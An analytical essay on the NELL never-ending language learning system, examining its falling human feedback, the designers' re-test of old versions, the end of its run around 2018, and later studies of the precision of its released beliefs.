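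By 2018 the designers were exploring another use for Pedro and Hruschka's approach: asking Twitter followers to choose which new relations would be most interesting for NELL to learn. A program called VerbKB had proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as possible relations, far too many for NELL's hardware and software. Voting on them was not yet part of NELL's routine. Three votes on each proposal would require 258,000 answers, about three times as many as all the negative labels from the first 58 months.

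### Less need for help, or fewer people looking?

In the caption to their 2018 chart, Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that human input had been dropping even as NELL's reading accuracy increased. NELL may have needed less help as it improved, but the number of negative labels would also fall if people checked fewer beliefs.

A lower error rate can explain only part of the drop. Labels fell from about 170 a day in mid-2010 to an average of 40 a day afterwards, a factor of more than four. If people had kept checking the same number of beliefs, the share of wrong ones would have had to fall just as much, from 29% before the first review to about 7%. The designers estimated that about 15% were wrong in March 2011, which would explain labels falling by half. The rest of the drop would have to come from people checking fewer beliefs.

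There was also more to correct as NELL grew. At 71% precision, the third of a million beliefs that NELL held before the first review in 2010 included about 97,000 errors. Unless their precision was above 95%, the 2 million high-confidence beliefs that it held in November 2014 included more errors than that.

Kisiel's messages support the second explanation more directly. In January 2011, a couple of months after the busiest period ended, he said the work had become too much for one reviewer. In July, he wrote in the Waterhaus thread that NELL's biggest limitation was a lack of "person-hours" to keep up with all the good ideas. He did not say the team had cut back because few errors were left to correct.

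The designers also thought that the heavy feedback of 2010 had temporarily boosted NELL's accuracy. If so, NELL was still benefiting from that much feedback when the heavy feedback stopped. NELL may well have been able to improve later with only about two labels per predicate per month, but its designers were also adding new modules during that time, and the label count does not include that help.

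The fall in feedback is therefore mostly evidence that people were checking less, and only weak evidence that NELL needed less correction. A count of the beliefs that people checked but left unmarked would have distinguished the two explanations, because the share of checked beliefs that people marked as wrong does not depend on how many they checked.

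## The re-test of old versions: did NELL read better in 2016 than in 2010?

NELL's knowledge base kept growing while people corrected it less often. Between November 2014 (iteration 886) and July 2017 (iteration 1,064), it grew from 89 million to 117 million beliefs, counting candidates, and the number of high-confidence beliefs rose from 2 million to 3.81 million. These totals don't show whether NELL had become better at reading. To test this, its designers trained NELL on copies of its old knowledge bases, had each of these versions read the Web, and judged samples of what each version found.

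### Growth and saturation

The totals imply these average rates:

| Period | Days per iteration | Beliefs added per month | High-confidence beliefs added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to November 2014 | 2.0 | 1.5 million | 34,000 |
| November 2014 to July 2017 | 5.4 | 0.9 million | 57,000 |

In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that NELL's high-confidence beliefs were growing more slowly than its total beliefs, and their growth had slowed further in the latest iterations. They said this was partly because NELL had already found nearly all the instances it could for predicates such as country.

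After 2014 the trend reversed. By July 2017 the number of high-confidence beliefs had grown by 90%, and the total number of beliefs by only 31%. New predicates probably contributed, since a new relation starts with easy facts to learn. The ontology grew from 607 predicates to 754, and about nine in ten of the new ones were relations. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of a relation OntExt had proposed between clothes that people wear together. NELL had since added thousands of instances of it, such as tuxedo jackets and ties.

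Some of the growth may also come from new modules. Each one can supply the second source that an existing candidate needs, even if NELL finds no new facts. After 2014 the designers added a module called Learned Embeddings, which represents phrases and categories as lists of numbers and adjusts them to fit NELL's existing beliefs. Because it learns from what the older modules found, it is not an independent source.

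These figures are hard to extend back in time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) is the final report on a project that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded from October 2012. It puts the knowledge base at 15 million beliefs when the project began, about 350,000 of them with high confidence. But NELL's designers had already reported 533,000 beliefs in March 2011, a count that excluded candidates. Either NELL had lost about a third of its accepted beliefs, or the two counts used different rules.

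### How the re-test worked

The designers recreated old versions of NELL because comparing scores from different years would have mixed changes in NELL with changes in the text and the judges. Mitchell and colleagues write that NELL's state at any time is "fully determined by its KB", or knowledge base. NELL derives its text patterns and page templates from its beliefs, so a saved set of beliefs is enough to reproduce them.

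For each version, they followed the same steps:

1. They took the knowledge base from a past iteration and had NELL retrain its modules on it, with the help of unlabelled Web text.
2. They had the retrained modules read NELL's 500 million stored pages, as well as the live Web as of 14 November 2014, and rank their predictions for 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations).
3. They left out any prediction on which a person had ever given NELL feedback, and kept the 1,000 most confident of the rest for each predicate.
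4. They judged 50 of these: the top 10, a random 20 from ranks 11 to 100, and a random 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000.

The 2015 paper covers ten versions, from iterations 166, 261, 337, 447, 490, 561, 641, 731, 791 and 886. A sample of 50 predictions from each version makes 500 per predicate, but versions often made the same prediction, so only about 350 were distinct. For 31 predicates, this comes to about 11,000 judgements.

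The 2018 paper adds iterations 960 and 1,026, from November 2015 and November 2016, but repeats the figures of 350 and 11,000. Those figures are probably left over from the earlier paper, because two more versions would have added as many as 3,100 predictions, and random draws from a list of 1,000 would seldom all repeat earlier ones.

This was a better test than the designers' earlier ones in some ways. In the 2010 experiment, judges checked only 300 beliefs to estimate overall precision. In the re-test, if several versions made the same prediction, one judgement counted for all of them, so a lenient or strict judge could not favour one version on that item. Later versions also didn't have to look for harder facts, because a version could list facts already in its knowledge base. A version from 2014 could still name Chicago as a city.

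NELL had been reading the same stored pages since 2010, so the re-test gives little evidence of how well it would have read unfamiliar text. The re-test does match the designers' original test of learning, which was whether NELL could read the same text better than before.

### The results

At iteration 886, precision at 10 averaged 0.85, so about 264 of the 310 top predictions were correct. Precision at 25 was 0.84. Mitchell and colleagues described a gradual upward trend in precision at 10, with the highest values in the latest iterations. However, iteration 166 also scored well, and every tested version from iteration 261 to 731 scored lower. The paper gives the earlier scores only as points on a chart, so the text doesn't show how much higher iteration 886 scored than iteration 166.

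Mean average precision over the top 1,000 predictions also rose, from 0.30 "initially" to 0.55 "today", according to Carnegie Mellon University's DARPA report. "Initially" could mean the first tested version, from autumn 2010, or the start of the DARPA project two years later. The difference may not matter much. The 2018 paper plots the scores without printing their values, but the chart's axis runs from 0.25 to 0.6, so no version can have scored far below 0.30.

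Mean average precision rose by 25 points, which is very unlikely to be explained by chance in which predictions were chosen for judging. Each judged prediction from ranks 101 to 1,000 represents 45 places in the list, so the results for a single predicate are rough. If half of the predictions in a list are correct, the estimate of that share has a margin of error of about 20 points. Averaging over 31 predicates reduces the margin to about 3.5 points, and the error in mean average precision should be similar.

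(The DARPA report describes the measurement as covering "a sample of 31,000 beliefs". That is the number of predictions each version ranked. People judged about 1,550 of them per version.)

It is less clear what the rise in mean average precision reflects, because neither paper gives the formula. The usual method goes down a version's own ranked list, takes the share of items correct so far at each correct item, and averages those shares. Researchers who compare several systems on a shared pool of judgements often divide the sum of the shares by the number of correct items that the systems found between them, which lowers a system's score for every correct item it missed.

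Suppose an older version gets 80 of its first 100 predictions right, evenly spread, and none of the other 900. A newer version gets 400 of its first 500 right, including the same 80, and none of the rest.

| Method | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the correct items in the version's own list | 80 × 0.8 / 80 = 0.80 | 400 × 0.8 / 400 = 0.80 |
| Divide by all 400 known correct items | 80 × 0.8 / 400 = 0.16 | 400 × 0.8 / 400 = 0.80 |

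If the designers used the second method, much of the rise from 0.30 to 0.55 could come from NELL recognising more of the less obvious instances, with little change at the top of the list. That would still be an improvement in reading, and it would help explain why mean average precision rose gradually while precision at 10 dipped for years.

If they used the first method, the score of 0.55 means that on average at most 55% of the 1,000 predictions for a predicate were correct, as long as the share of correct predictions declines down the list. Under that condition, a list's average precision can't be lower than the share correct in the whole list. Small categories account for some of the errors, since they have too few members to fill a list of 1,000.

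### The high score at iteration 166

NELL reached iteration 166 around the end of October 2010, just after the busiest period of human correction. Mitchell and colleagues thought this feedback had probably raised NELL's accuracy temporarily. This is plausible, because the labels and bulk deletions had left NELL's modules with cleaner training examples.

If this explanation is right, NELL did not keep the accuracy that people had helped it reach once they corrected it less, which is a bad sign for self-training. NELL probably reached iteration 731 in 2013 or early 2014, so for about three years every version the designers tested was less precise in its top ten predictions than the version from autumn 2010, even though NELL had far more beliefs to learn from.

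It surpassed that level only at the end of the period. By then the designers had added OpenEval, a module that searches the Web for text about a candidate belief and uses it to judge whether the belief is true. They added it during the DARPA project, so no earlier than October 2012. The timing is consistent with new modules causing the recovery, but it is weak evidence because NELL also gained beliefs and human labels over the same years.

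The design of the re-test may have produced part of iteration 166's high score. The re-test left out predictions that people had labelled, because NELL had trained on those labels. Nearly all the labels marked errors, and almost a third dated from the months just before iteration 166, so the typical mistakes of that period were the most likely to be missing from the lists. A version from 2012 made newer mistakes. People had labelled fewer of these, so more of them stayed in its lists and lowered its score.

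This effect could be large enough to matter. The heavy feedback of 2010 amounted to about 43 labels for each of the 607 predicates that NELL had by late 2014, and removing even one or two errors noticeably changes a top-ten list. The designers could have checked for the effect by putting the labelled predictions back and rescoring the lists.

Testing an earlier version would have helped too. According to the 2018 paper, the tested iterations span NELL's history from its inception in January 2010, but the first is iteration 166, so "2010" in the re-test means NELL after five months of intensive correction. Nobody re-tested iteration 66, from the end of the 67-day run, or iteration 99, from just before the first review. If iteration 99 had scored much lower than iteration 166, that would be strong evidence that human feedback improved NELL's accuracy.

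In the earlier *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell showed both precision at 10 and mean average precision on a slide headed "NELL Is Improving Over Time". His 2017 slides and the 2018 paper show only mean average precision, so there is no published precision at 10 for the versions from 2015 and 2016.

### Did NELL improve by itself?

The answer depends partly on which software the designers ran. They don't say, but they very probably ran the November 2014 software for the first ten versions. They describe restoring only the knowledge base, which determines NELL's state only if the software is fixed. Running the original programs again would also have been difficult, because CPL, the module that learns text patterns, had a different implementation until 2013.

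If the software was the same each time, the first ten scores measure how well NELL's old knowledge bases worked as training material. The beliefs NELL held in 2014 trained its modules better than the beliefs it held in 2010, at least by mean average precision. The scores don't show how well NELL read in 2010, because the re-test used the old beliefs to train modules that did not exist then. The whole system may have improved more between 2010 and 2014 than the re-test indicates.

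A larger knowledge base can improve a program's predictions in a fairly direct way, as an example in Mitchell's 2014 slides shows. To work out which country Pittsburgh is in, NELL's later inference module, PRA (Path Ranking Algorithm), follows chains of stored beliefs:

- One chain goes from Pittsburgh to its state, Pennsylvania, then to other cities in Pennsylvania, then to the countries those cities are in. It leads to the United States with a probability of 0.8, and NELL has learned to give this kind of chain a weight of 0.32.
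- Another goes from Pittsburgh to companies located there, such as Delta, then to other places where those companies are located, such as Atlanta and Tokyo, then to the countries of those places. It leads to the United States with a probability of 0.6 and has a weight of 0.20.

PRA combines these and other chains to estimate a 58% probability that Pittsburgh is in the United States. The first chain would become more reliable with more beliefs about Pennsylvania's cities. Mitchell listed this as one of the method's advantages, but it depends on the added beliefs being mostly true. The re-test scored what NELL extracted from Web text, so PRA may have contributed only indirectly, by improving the beliefs used to train the reading modules.

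Even with the software held constant, the re-test can't separate NELL's own learning from the help it received. Modules that people had added along the way helped produce the 2014 knowledge base. If one of them, OpenEval, kept many false candidates out, the 2014 beliefs would be better training material even if the original four modules had stopped improving in 2011. The 2014 knowledge base also reflected more than three times as many human labels as the one from iteration 166.

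Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that they had developed the system by "manually introducing new types of learning tasks over time". The number of tasks rose from about 2,500 in 2014 to about 4,100 in 2018. To isolate the effect of self-training, they would have had to keep a copy of the 2010 software running without new modules or labels and test its knowledge base in 2014 alongside NELL's own.

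The scores for 2015 and 2016 are harder to interpret. In a footnote, Mitchell and colleagues say they tested these two versions on the Web as it existed in November 2015 and November 2016. Nobody can query the live Web of a past date, so they must have run these tests at the time, probably with the software NELL was using by then.

| Comparison | Beliefs | Software | Live Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations 166 to 886 with each other | different | probably the same | the same |
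| Iteration 886 with iteration 960 or 1,026 | different | probably different | different |

The change in the Web affected at least two modules, OpenEval and SEAL, which rely on search results. Better search results in 2016 would have raised NELL's score even if NELL had learned nothing since 2014, while more spam would have lowered it. The designers could have measured this effect by rerunning iteration 886 on the Web of 2016. Mean average precision provides fairly good evidence that NELL read better in 2014 than in late 2010, but the evidence for further improvement up to 2016 is weaker.

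### How far 31 predicates represent the rest

The 31 predicates were about 5% of the 607 that NELL had in late 2014. Both papers call them a representative sample, but neither lists them or explains how the designers chose them. They come from NELL's "current ontology" according to the 2015 paper, and from its "initial ontology" according to the 2018 paper. The 2018 description is more plausible, because NELL could not have made predictions at iteration 166 for a relation that OntExt created later.

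If "initial" means the 178 predicates of early 2010, about three quarters of the 2018 ontology could not have been selected. The re-test would then cover only the part of NELL that had trained longest and that people had reviewed most often. The newer part also consists largely of relations, which made up 42% of the tested predicates but 54% of the ontology in 2014 and 61% in 2018. Mitchell and colleagues found that at least one module, Learned Embeddings, was generally less accurate on relations than on categories, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from.

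NELL's accuracy also varied between predicates, from well above 95% to well below 50% in the top 1,000. If precision at 10 had a standard deviation of 25 points between predicates, the average for 31 randomly chosen predicates would estimate the average for the whole ontology with a margin of error of about nine points. This matters less for comparisons between versions, because the test used the same 31 predicates for every version.

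### The precision of the stored beliefs

NELL's designers seem to have published only one precision figure for the whole knowledge base after 2010, the estimate of "approx 85% correct" in their March 2011 slides. The 2015 paper, the 2018 paper and the DARPA report contain no later figure.

The 0.85 from November 2014 covers only the ten most confident predictions for each of 31 predicates. By then NELL had an average of about 3,300 high-confidence beliefs per predicate, so ten predictions correspond to about 0.3% of them.

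Some of the designers' descriptions make the confusion more likely. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that "the accuracy of its most confident beliefs" had grown along with the knowledge base. Their evidence was the lists of 1,000 predictions. Even if every listed prediction were a stored belief, the lists for one version would cover less than 1% of NELL's 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs.

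Carnegie Mellon University went further in the DARPA report, writing that the knowledge base had grown "by an order of magnitude in size and in quality". The counts support the claim about size, since the total number of beliefs grew eightfold and the number of high-confidence beliefs grew elevenfold. The report gives no measure of the quality of the stored beliefs, and mean average precision less than doubled.

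NELL's designers could have measured the precision of its stored beliefs directly with little extra work. A random sample of 400 high-confidence beliefs has a margin of error of at most five percentage points, however large the knowledge base is, and 400 judgements are less than 4% of the 11,000 they made for the re-test. They also had the old knowledge bases, so they could have tracked precision from 2010 to 2016 with 400 judgements for each of the twelve versions, or 4,800 in all.

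## The end of the run, and what later checks found in the released beliefs

In 2017, Mitchell still described NELL's task as "run 24x7, forever", but the run seems to have ended a year or two later. There is no known public announcement of a last iteration or stated reason for stopping.

The best evidence for the date is a sample entry on Hugging Face's page *Never Ending Language Learning (NELL)*, which offers the beliefs of iteration 1115 for download. The page doesn't date those beliefs, but the sample entry comes from iteration 1103 and includes dates. CPL, the module that learns text patterns, worked on the entry on 8 March 2018, and NELL promoted the belief on 18 March. If the next twelve iterations also took more than nine days each, NELL finished iteration 1115 in July 2018 or later. At its average pace since July 2017, about six days per iteration, it would have finished by early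 June. Summer 2018 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though 1115 may not have been the last iteration.

NELL's website failed some months afterwards. In Carnegie Mellon University's online discussion group for NELL, one user asked about an outage on 20 February 2019, and another wrote on 6 March that the server had been down "for a while now". Those are the group's two newest threads. Neither has a reply, and neither does a December 2018 question about downloading NELL's inference rules. Of the 27 threads before these three, 24 got replies, mostly from Bryan Kisiel of the NELL team. He was still answering questions in late August 2018, when he referred to "the system in use for English".

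NELL's run most likely ended between the summer of 2018 and early 2019. It could have kept reading after its Web server failed, since the two need not have shared a machine, but there were no replies after August and there is no sign of a later iteration. Money or staff may have run out, though this is a guess. A DARPA-funded project that had supported NELL was over by 2017, and Kisiel had complained of a lack of staff as early as 2011. Outsiders could not have kept NELL going, because nearly all of its source code was in a private repository.

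### What the release contains

The Hugging Face copy has 2,766,079 promoted beliefs from iteration 1115 and 32,687,353 candidates from iteration 1110. Both numbers are well below the designers' totals for July 2017, which were 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs and 117 million beliefs of any kind. The designers probably counted differently from whoever prepared the files. NELL may have deleted some beliefs in between, but it is hard to see why it would have discarded more than two thirds of its candidates in a year.

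Each row has a belief, a score, the iteration in which NELL promoted it and a summary of the evidence. The sample entry classifies Aspect Medical Systems as a biotechnology company. SEAL, the module that reads lists and tables, found the name on two Web pages in February 2011. CPL's 2018 evidence was six text patterns, including "research support from X", "grant support from X" and "research grant support from X". Five of the six concern grants or research support, so they overlap, as the "heart full of X" patterns for emotions did in 2010.

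The score is 0.924. Under the 2010 formula, six patterns alone would have given 0.984, so NELL must have calculated this score differently. The entry attributes the promotion to a component named ErrorBasedIntegrator, which suggests that by 2018 NELL took some account of how often each module was wrong. According to Hugging Face, however, the scores are not probabilities, so a user can't average them to find what share of the beliefs is correct.

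The same page warns that errors may run "as high as 30%". Its only reference for this is an encyclopaedia article, so the figure does not come from a check of the 2.77 million beliefs.

The release also includes about 21 million snippets of text as evidence for the beliefs. For CPL, these are only the learned patterns with the names filled in. Someone who looked up "persistent cookies" in a file like this would find "persistent cookies are enabled in", without the surrounding sentence that would show what the words meant.

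### Sports beliefs: 91% correct

The most careful check of NELL's beliefs from after 2010 was a by-product of Ojha and Talukdar's *KGEval* (2016), which aimed to estimate the accuracy of a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts, such as NELL's) with as few human judgements as possible. Its method uses the links between facts. If a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, a program can infer that Joe Louis Arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. If the person also confirms that the Red Wings' home city is Detroit, the program can infer that the arena is in Detroit. In the paper's illustration, three human judgements are enough to evaluate eight beliefs.

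To find out whether the method worked, they needed a set of beliefs for which they already knew every answer. They chose 1,860 of NELL's beliefs about athletes, coaches, teams, leagues and stadiums, covering 18 predicates, and had people judge them all. The result was that 91.34% were correct. This figure doesn't depend on the method's inferences, because people labelled every belief in the set. (The method itself did well. It came within half a percentage point of the true figure after 140 judgements, while random sampling needed 623 to settle and was still 1.3 points off.)

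The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had "master" status for good past work. They read each belief as an English sentence, with links to Web searches, and received one cent per belief, or $18.60 for the whole set. They could mark a belief as ambiguous, an option meant for extractions that made little sense to an outsider. Ojha and Talukdar decided those cases themselves.

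Partha Talukdar co-wrote the 2015 paper on NELL, so this check was not fully independent, although paid workers did most of the judging. None of the other researchers whose checks appear below co-wrote that paper.

The workers' mistakes could have substantially affected the precision estimate of 91.34%. Ojha and Talukdar compared the workers' labels with those of experts on 100 random beliefs and found 93% agreement. At a 7% error rate, about 130 of the 1,860 labels would be wrong, compared with the 161 beliefs that the workers marked as false. The true precision would be 84% if all the wrong labels were for false beliefs that workers had accepted, and 98% if all were for true beliefs that they had rejected. The two kinds of mistake probably cancelled out to some extent, but the estimate is not accurate to two decimal places.

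How Ojha and Talukdar selected the beliefs matters even more. They applied the highest-ranked inference rules of PRA, NELL's later inference module, to the sports beliefs and kept only the beliefs that appeared in the resulting inferences. Each selected belief therefore had to fit into a chain with others, such as one linking a stadium, its team and the team's city. An isolated error, such as a stray phrase that NELL had mistaken for a sports position, was unlikely to be selected. The 1,860 beliefs were not a random sample of NELL's beliefs, or even of its sports beliefs, so the 1.3-point margin of error that one could calculate for a random sample of that size does not apply.

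### One set of labels in many papers

Other researchers adopted the 1,860 beliefs as a standard test set because someone had already paid for the labels. The set often appears in their papers simply as "NELL", with an accuracy of 0.91. All of these papers rely on the same judgements by the same workers, so the figure's appearance in several recent papers is not repeated confirmation.

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) pointed out that the usual formula for a margin of error can produce an interval of zero width. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) demonstrated this on the NELL set by simulating an analyst who judges randomly chosen beliefs until the margin is five points or less. In 7% of 1,000 runs, the analyst stopped after 30 beliefs, all of them correct, and so reported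 an accuracy of 100% with a margin of zero.

That is about as often as one would expect. If 91.34% of the beliefs are correct, the chance of drawing 30 correct ones in a row is 0.9134<sup>30</sup>, or 6.6%. Marchesin and Silvello propose a Bayesian interval as the remedy, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the data. If the analyst starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, 30 correct beliefs out of 30 give a 95% interval from about 91% to 100%.

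They also estimated how much work such a check takes. For a margin of error of five points on the NELL set, people had to judge about 100 beliefs on average. That takes roughly two hours, at 45 seconds to identify each new entity and 25 seconds to check each fact. A less accurate knowledge base needs a larger sample. At 74%, NELL's precision after its first 67 days, people would have to judge about 300 beliefs, which would take at most six hours. Anyone could check the final release this way, but none of the studies described here did. Researchers who develop estimation methods need sets with known answers, so they have little reason to sample beliefs that haven't been judged yet.

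Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tested whether language models could judge the beliefs instead. They asked four models whether each NELL belief was correct, without letting them search for evidence. The first two percentages in each row below are theirs. The last column, derived from them, is the share of all 1,860 beliefs that the model would have called correct.

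| Model | True beliefs accepted | False beliefs rejected | Implied precision of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 91% | 43% | 88% |
| Cohere Command R | 88% | 57% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 65% | 78% |
| Mistral Nemo | 72% | 78% | 68% |

For Cohere's model, for example, the calculation is 0.88 × 0.91 + 0.43 × 0.09 ≈ 0.84. Llama comes closest to the workers' 91%, but only because it accepted more than half of the beliefs that people had marked as false, which partly offset the true beliefs it wrongly rejected.

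Some of the disagreement could be because facts have changed. The Red Wings left Joe Louis Arena in 2017, so a statement that it is their home stadium was true when Ojha and Talukdar wrote but is false today. NELL's own judges accepted facts that used to be true. Anyone who reuses old labels has to do the same, but a language model may not do so.

Marchesin and colleagues concluded that these models should not replace human judges. Across all the datasets they tested, estimates taken directly from a model were up to 45% off. They used the models only to sort entities into groups of similar likely accuracy, then had people judge a sample from each group. This reduced the human work by 11% to 54% on real knowledge graphs.

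Another way to save work is to compare NELL with a second knowledge graph. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) describes a program that uses YAGO, a knowledge graph with an estimated accuracy of 95%, to look for errors in NELL's facts. The paper tests the program on real errors that people had marked. But YAGO can help only where the two graphs overlap. Only 27 of YAGO's relations shared entities with the NELL data, while NELL had several hundred relations.

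### NELL-995 and the complaint about nonsense

Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, gave a much harsher verdict on NELL-995, a set of 154,213 facts from iteration 995, which NELL probably reached in the spring of 2016. Researchers use the set as a benchmark for programs that predict missing links in a knowledge graph. Safavi and Koutra wrote that many of its facts were "nonsensical or overly generic" and that it was not a meaningful dataset for this purpose. Their two examples were a politician named "jobs" who works for a county named "god", and Buddha as a parent of Jesus.

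Safavi and Koutra based this on what they called a cursory inspection, and they did not count the errors. They were also introducing their own benchmark, which gave them a reason to look for faults in existing ones. A set of this size would contain thousands of errors as bad as their examples even if it were mostly correct. At the 91% precision of the sports beliefs, NELL-995 would have about 13,400 false facts, or about one in 11. "Many" of the facts could therefore be nonsense whether the precision was 91% or 60%.

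NELL's mean average precision has also been cited as below 50% at around iteration 1,000. This figure comes from the designers' re-test, for which the university reported a slightly higher value, 0.55. It rates ranked predictions rather than stored facts like those in NELL-995, so it does not mean that more than half of the facts were wrong.

The complaint is serious for a benchmark even if most of the entries are correct. If the test includes the claim that Buddha was a parent of Jesus, a program scores higher for predicting it than for giving a sensible answer.

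### Why the figures differ

| Check | Facts examined | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 4,511 random facts from 23 predicates, mostly about sports, iteration 165 | the researchers | 80% of promoted facts correct |
| Ojha and Talukdar | 1,860 sports beliefs that took part in highly ranked rules | Mechanical Turk workers | 91% correct |
| Safavi and Koutra | a quick look at NELL-995 | the researchers | "many" nonsensical or generic, no count |
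| Marchesin and colleagues | the same 1,860 beliefs | four language models | 68% to 88% (calculated) |

Part of the spread comes from the subject. Sport suited NELL unusually well, because teams, leagues and results appear on countless pages in regular forms, and the ontology had many relations that could check one another. The 67-day run of 2010 shows how much this can matter, since five of the fourteen predicates that judges examined separately were relations about sport. Here is what their samples imply for the whole run:

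| Relation | Beliefs promoted | Correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| athletePlaysForTeam | 456 | 456 |
| coachesTeam | 329 | 329 |
| teamPlaysAgainstTeam | 1,068 | 1,057 |
| teamPlaysSport | 251 | 249 |
| teamWonTrophy | 397 | 256 |
| All five | 2,501 | 2,347 |

Someone who had checked only these relations would have reported a precision of 94%, or 99% if the sample had left out trophies. The precision of the whole knowledge base that same day was 74%.

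We can therefore infer little about the precision of the full release from the 91% for the later sports beliefs. If sports beliefs like those make up 5% of the release and the rest are 74% correct, as in 2010, the overall precision is 0.05 × 91 + 0.95 × 74, or about 75%. It would be 91% if the rest were as accurate as the sports beliefs, and the sample is consistent with both figures.

Jiang and colleagues also worked mostly on sport, yet they found an accuracy of 80%. They sampled facts at random within their chosen predicates, so an isolated error was as likely to be picked as a well-connected fact. That probably explains some of the eleven-point gap. NELL may also have improved after iteration 165, and the Mechanical Turk workers may have been more lenient. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

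A check's result also depends on whether it includes candidates. Jiang and colleagues found that many candidates were correct, but when Pujara and colleagues ranked them, precision fell steeply down the list. In the Hugging Face copy, candidates outnumber promoted beliefs by twelve to one, so a user who loads both files without separating them gets mostly candidates. If 91% of the promoted beliefs and 40% of the candidates were correct (the 40% is an invented figure), the two files together would be 44% correct.

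Finally, the judges applied different standards. The Mechanical Turk workers decided whether a sentence was true, and NELL's belief that "little beetles" is an arthropod would pass. Safavi and Koutra also objected to facts too generic to be worth predicting, and by that standard the same belief would count against NELL.

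## How the designers judged success

NELL's designers wanted to know both whether its stored facts were true and whether a program could keep learning for years, as people do. In a profile by Carnegie Mellon University, Mitchell contrasted NELL with ordinary machine-learning programs, which "analyze a single data set, output an answer, and then you turn them off."

### The standard

In 2010, success meant doing the two daily tasks, reading more and reading better. Mitchell gave a broader goal in the abstract of his 2014 talk: machines that learn many different things over years and become better learners over time. The full standard appeared in 2015. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that nobody would truly understand human or machine learning until they could build programs that, like people:

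- learn many types of knowledge,
- learn from years of diverse experience, mostly without a teacher,
- learn in stages, so that earlier knowledge makes later learning possible,
- avoid getting stuck on a plateau, by examining their own performance and giving themselves new concepts and new things to learn.

An earlier program apparently could not have met the last requirement. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which invented concepts and used them to invent more complex ones. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Lenat never ran it for a sustained period because he had determined that it would soon stop improving.

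NELL had been running for five years when its designers published this standard, so they already knew what it was good at. But they don't seem to have written the standard to make NELL look good, since they claimed only that it had "some" of the desired properties ("a number of" them in 2018) and admitted that it was weak at examining its own performance.

NELL's experience was mostly self-supervised, measured by training examples. By November 2014 people had supplied about 7,000 seeds and 85,088 negative labels, and NELL held 2 million high-confidence beliefs, about 22 times the number of seeds and labels combined. This count leaves out the modules and most of the ontology, which people also supplied. Mitchell didn't think human help disqualified a learner. After telling the *New York Times* that NELL still needed some, he added, in the extract that Moral Machines published, "But you and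 I don't learn in isolation either."

### The formal version

Mitchell and colleagues also defined a never-ending learning problem as a pair (L, C), where L is a set of learning tasks and C is a set of constraints that link them.

Each learning task L<sub>i</sub> has three parts, ⟨T<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>i</sub>, E<sub>i</sub>⟩:

- T<sub>i</sub> is the thing to be done, described as a function from a set of inputs X<sub>i</sub> to a set of outputs Y<sub>i</sub>.
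- P<sub>i</sub> is a performance measure, which gives every possible function a score. The best function is the one with the highest score, f<sub>i</sub>* = argmax P<sub>i</sub>(f).
- E<sub>i</sub> is the type of experience the program learns from.

Each constraint in C is a pair ⟨φ<sub>k</sub>, V<sub>k</sub>⟩, where V<sub>k</sub> lists the tasks the constraint links and φ<sub>k</sub> is a number that measures how well their current solutions fit together.

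In CMC's task of recognising cities, for example, the inputs are noun phrases, the outputs are yes and no, and the performance measure is accuracy. The experience consists of the seeds, human labels, NELL's own beliefs and a great deal of unlabelled text. One constraint links this task to CPL's task of recognising cities from text patterns, since the two should give the same answer for the same phrase. φ for that constraint could be the share of phrases on which they agree.

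The definition also covers programs that don't read. In the designers' example, a robot learns one function that chooses actions and another that predicts what each action will do. The constraint is that the chosen actions should reach the goal according to the predictions, so improving either function can help improve the other.

In 2010 NELL was learning 531 functions. Mitchell and colleagues put the number at over 4,100 in 2018, linked by more than a million constraints. Their description of the modules gives a similar total:

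| Kind of function | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Does this phrase belong to this category? (293 categories, at least 5 methods) | 1,465 |
| Does this pair satisfy this relation? (461 relations, 4 methods) | 1,844 |
| Are these two phrases synonyms? (293 categories, 2 methods) | 586 |
| Which new instances of this relation follow from stored beliefs? | 461 |
| Total | 4,356 |

By this definition, a never-ending learner succeeds if its functions improve over time on their performance measures and on the constraints. The definition doesn't cover cases where some functions improve while others get worse, as happened with NELL in 2010. The designers dealt with this by scoring NELL's predictions for 31 predicates and publishing only the averages over time, so a few predicates could have got steadily worse without anyone outside the project knowing. Neither paper reports whether NELL got better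 at satisfying its constraints.

The definition also applies to the functions, not the facts they have produced, so a program could meet it while the precision of its knowledge base fell.

### The verdicts of 2010, 2015 and 2018

The designers became more confident after 2010, but they had also changed the kind of evidence they used.

| Year | Verdict | Main evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | promising | precision of newly promoted beliefs: 90%, 71%, then 57% |
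| 2015 | clearly improving | precision at 10 of 0.85 and rising mean average precision, ten versions |
| 2018 | clearly improving | rising mean average precision, twelve versions |

Carlson and colleagues called their results promising, though they wrote in the same discussion that precision "declines slowly over time". They argued that NELL was learning because it produced new beliefs, text patterns, page templates and rules every day. That is weak evidence that it was learning to read better, because the new patterns included bad ones such as "X are enabled in". But the decline in precision isn't good evidence that NELL was reading worse, either. The designers' own test was whether NELL could extract more from the previous day's text, more accurately, and they did not report running it.

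The re-test of old versions was much closer to that test. Based on it, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that NELL was "successfully learning to improve its reading competence over time", but immediately added that the number of high-confidence beliefs was growing more slowly than before. In 2018 they repeated the verdict almost word for word and left out the reservation. By then this growth had picked up again, though the two newest versions had read a later Web than the others.

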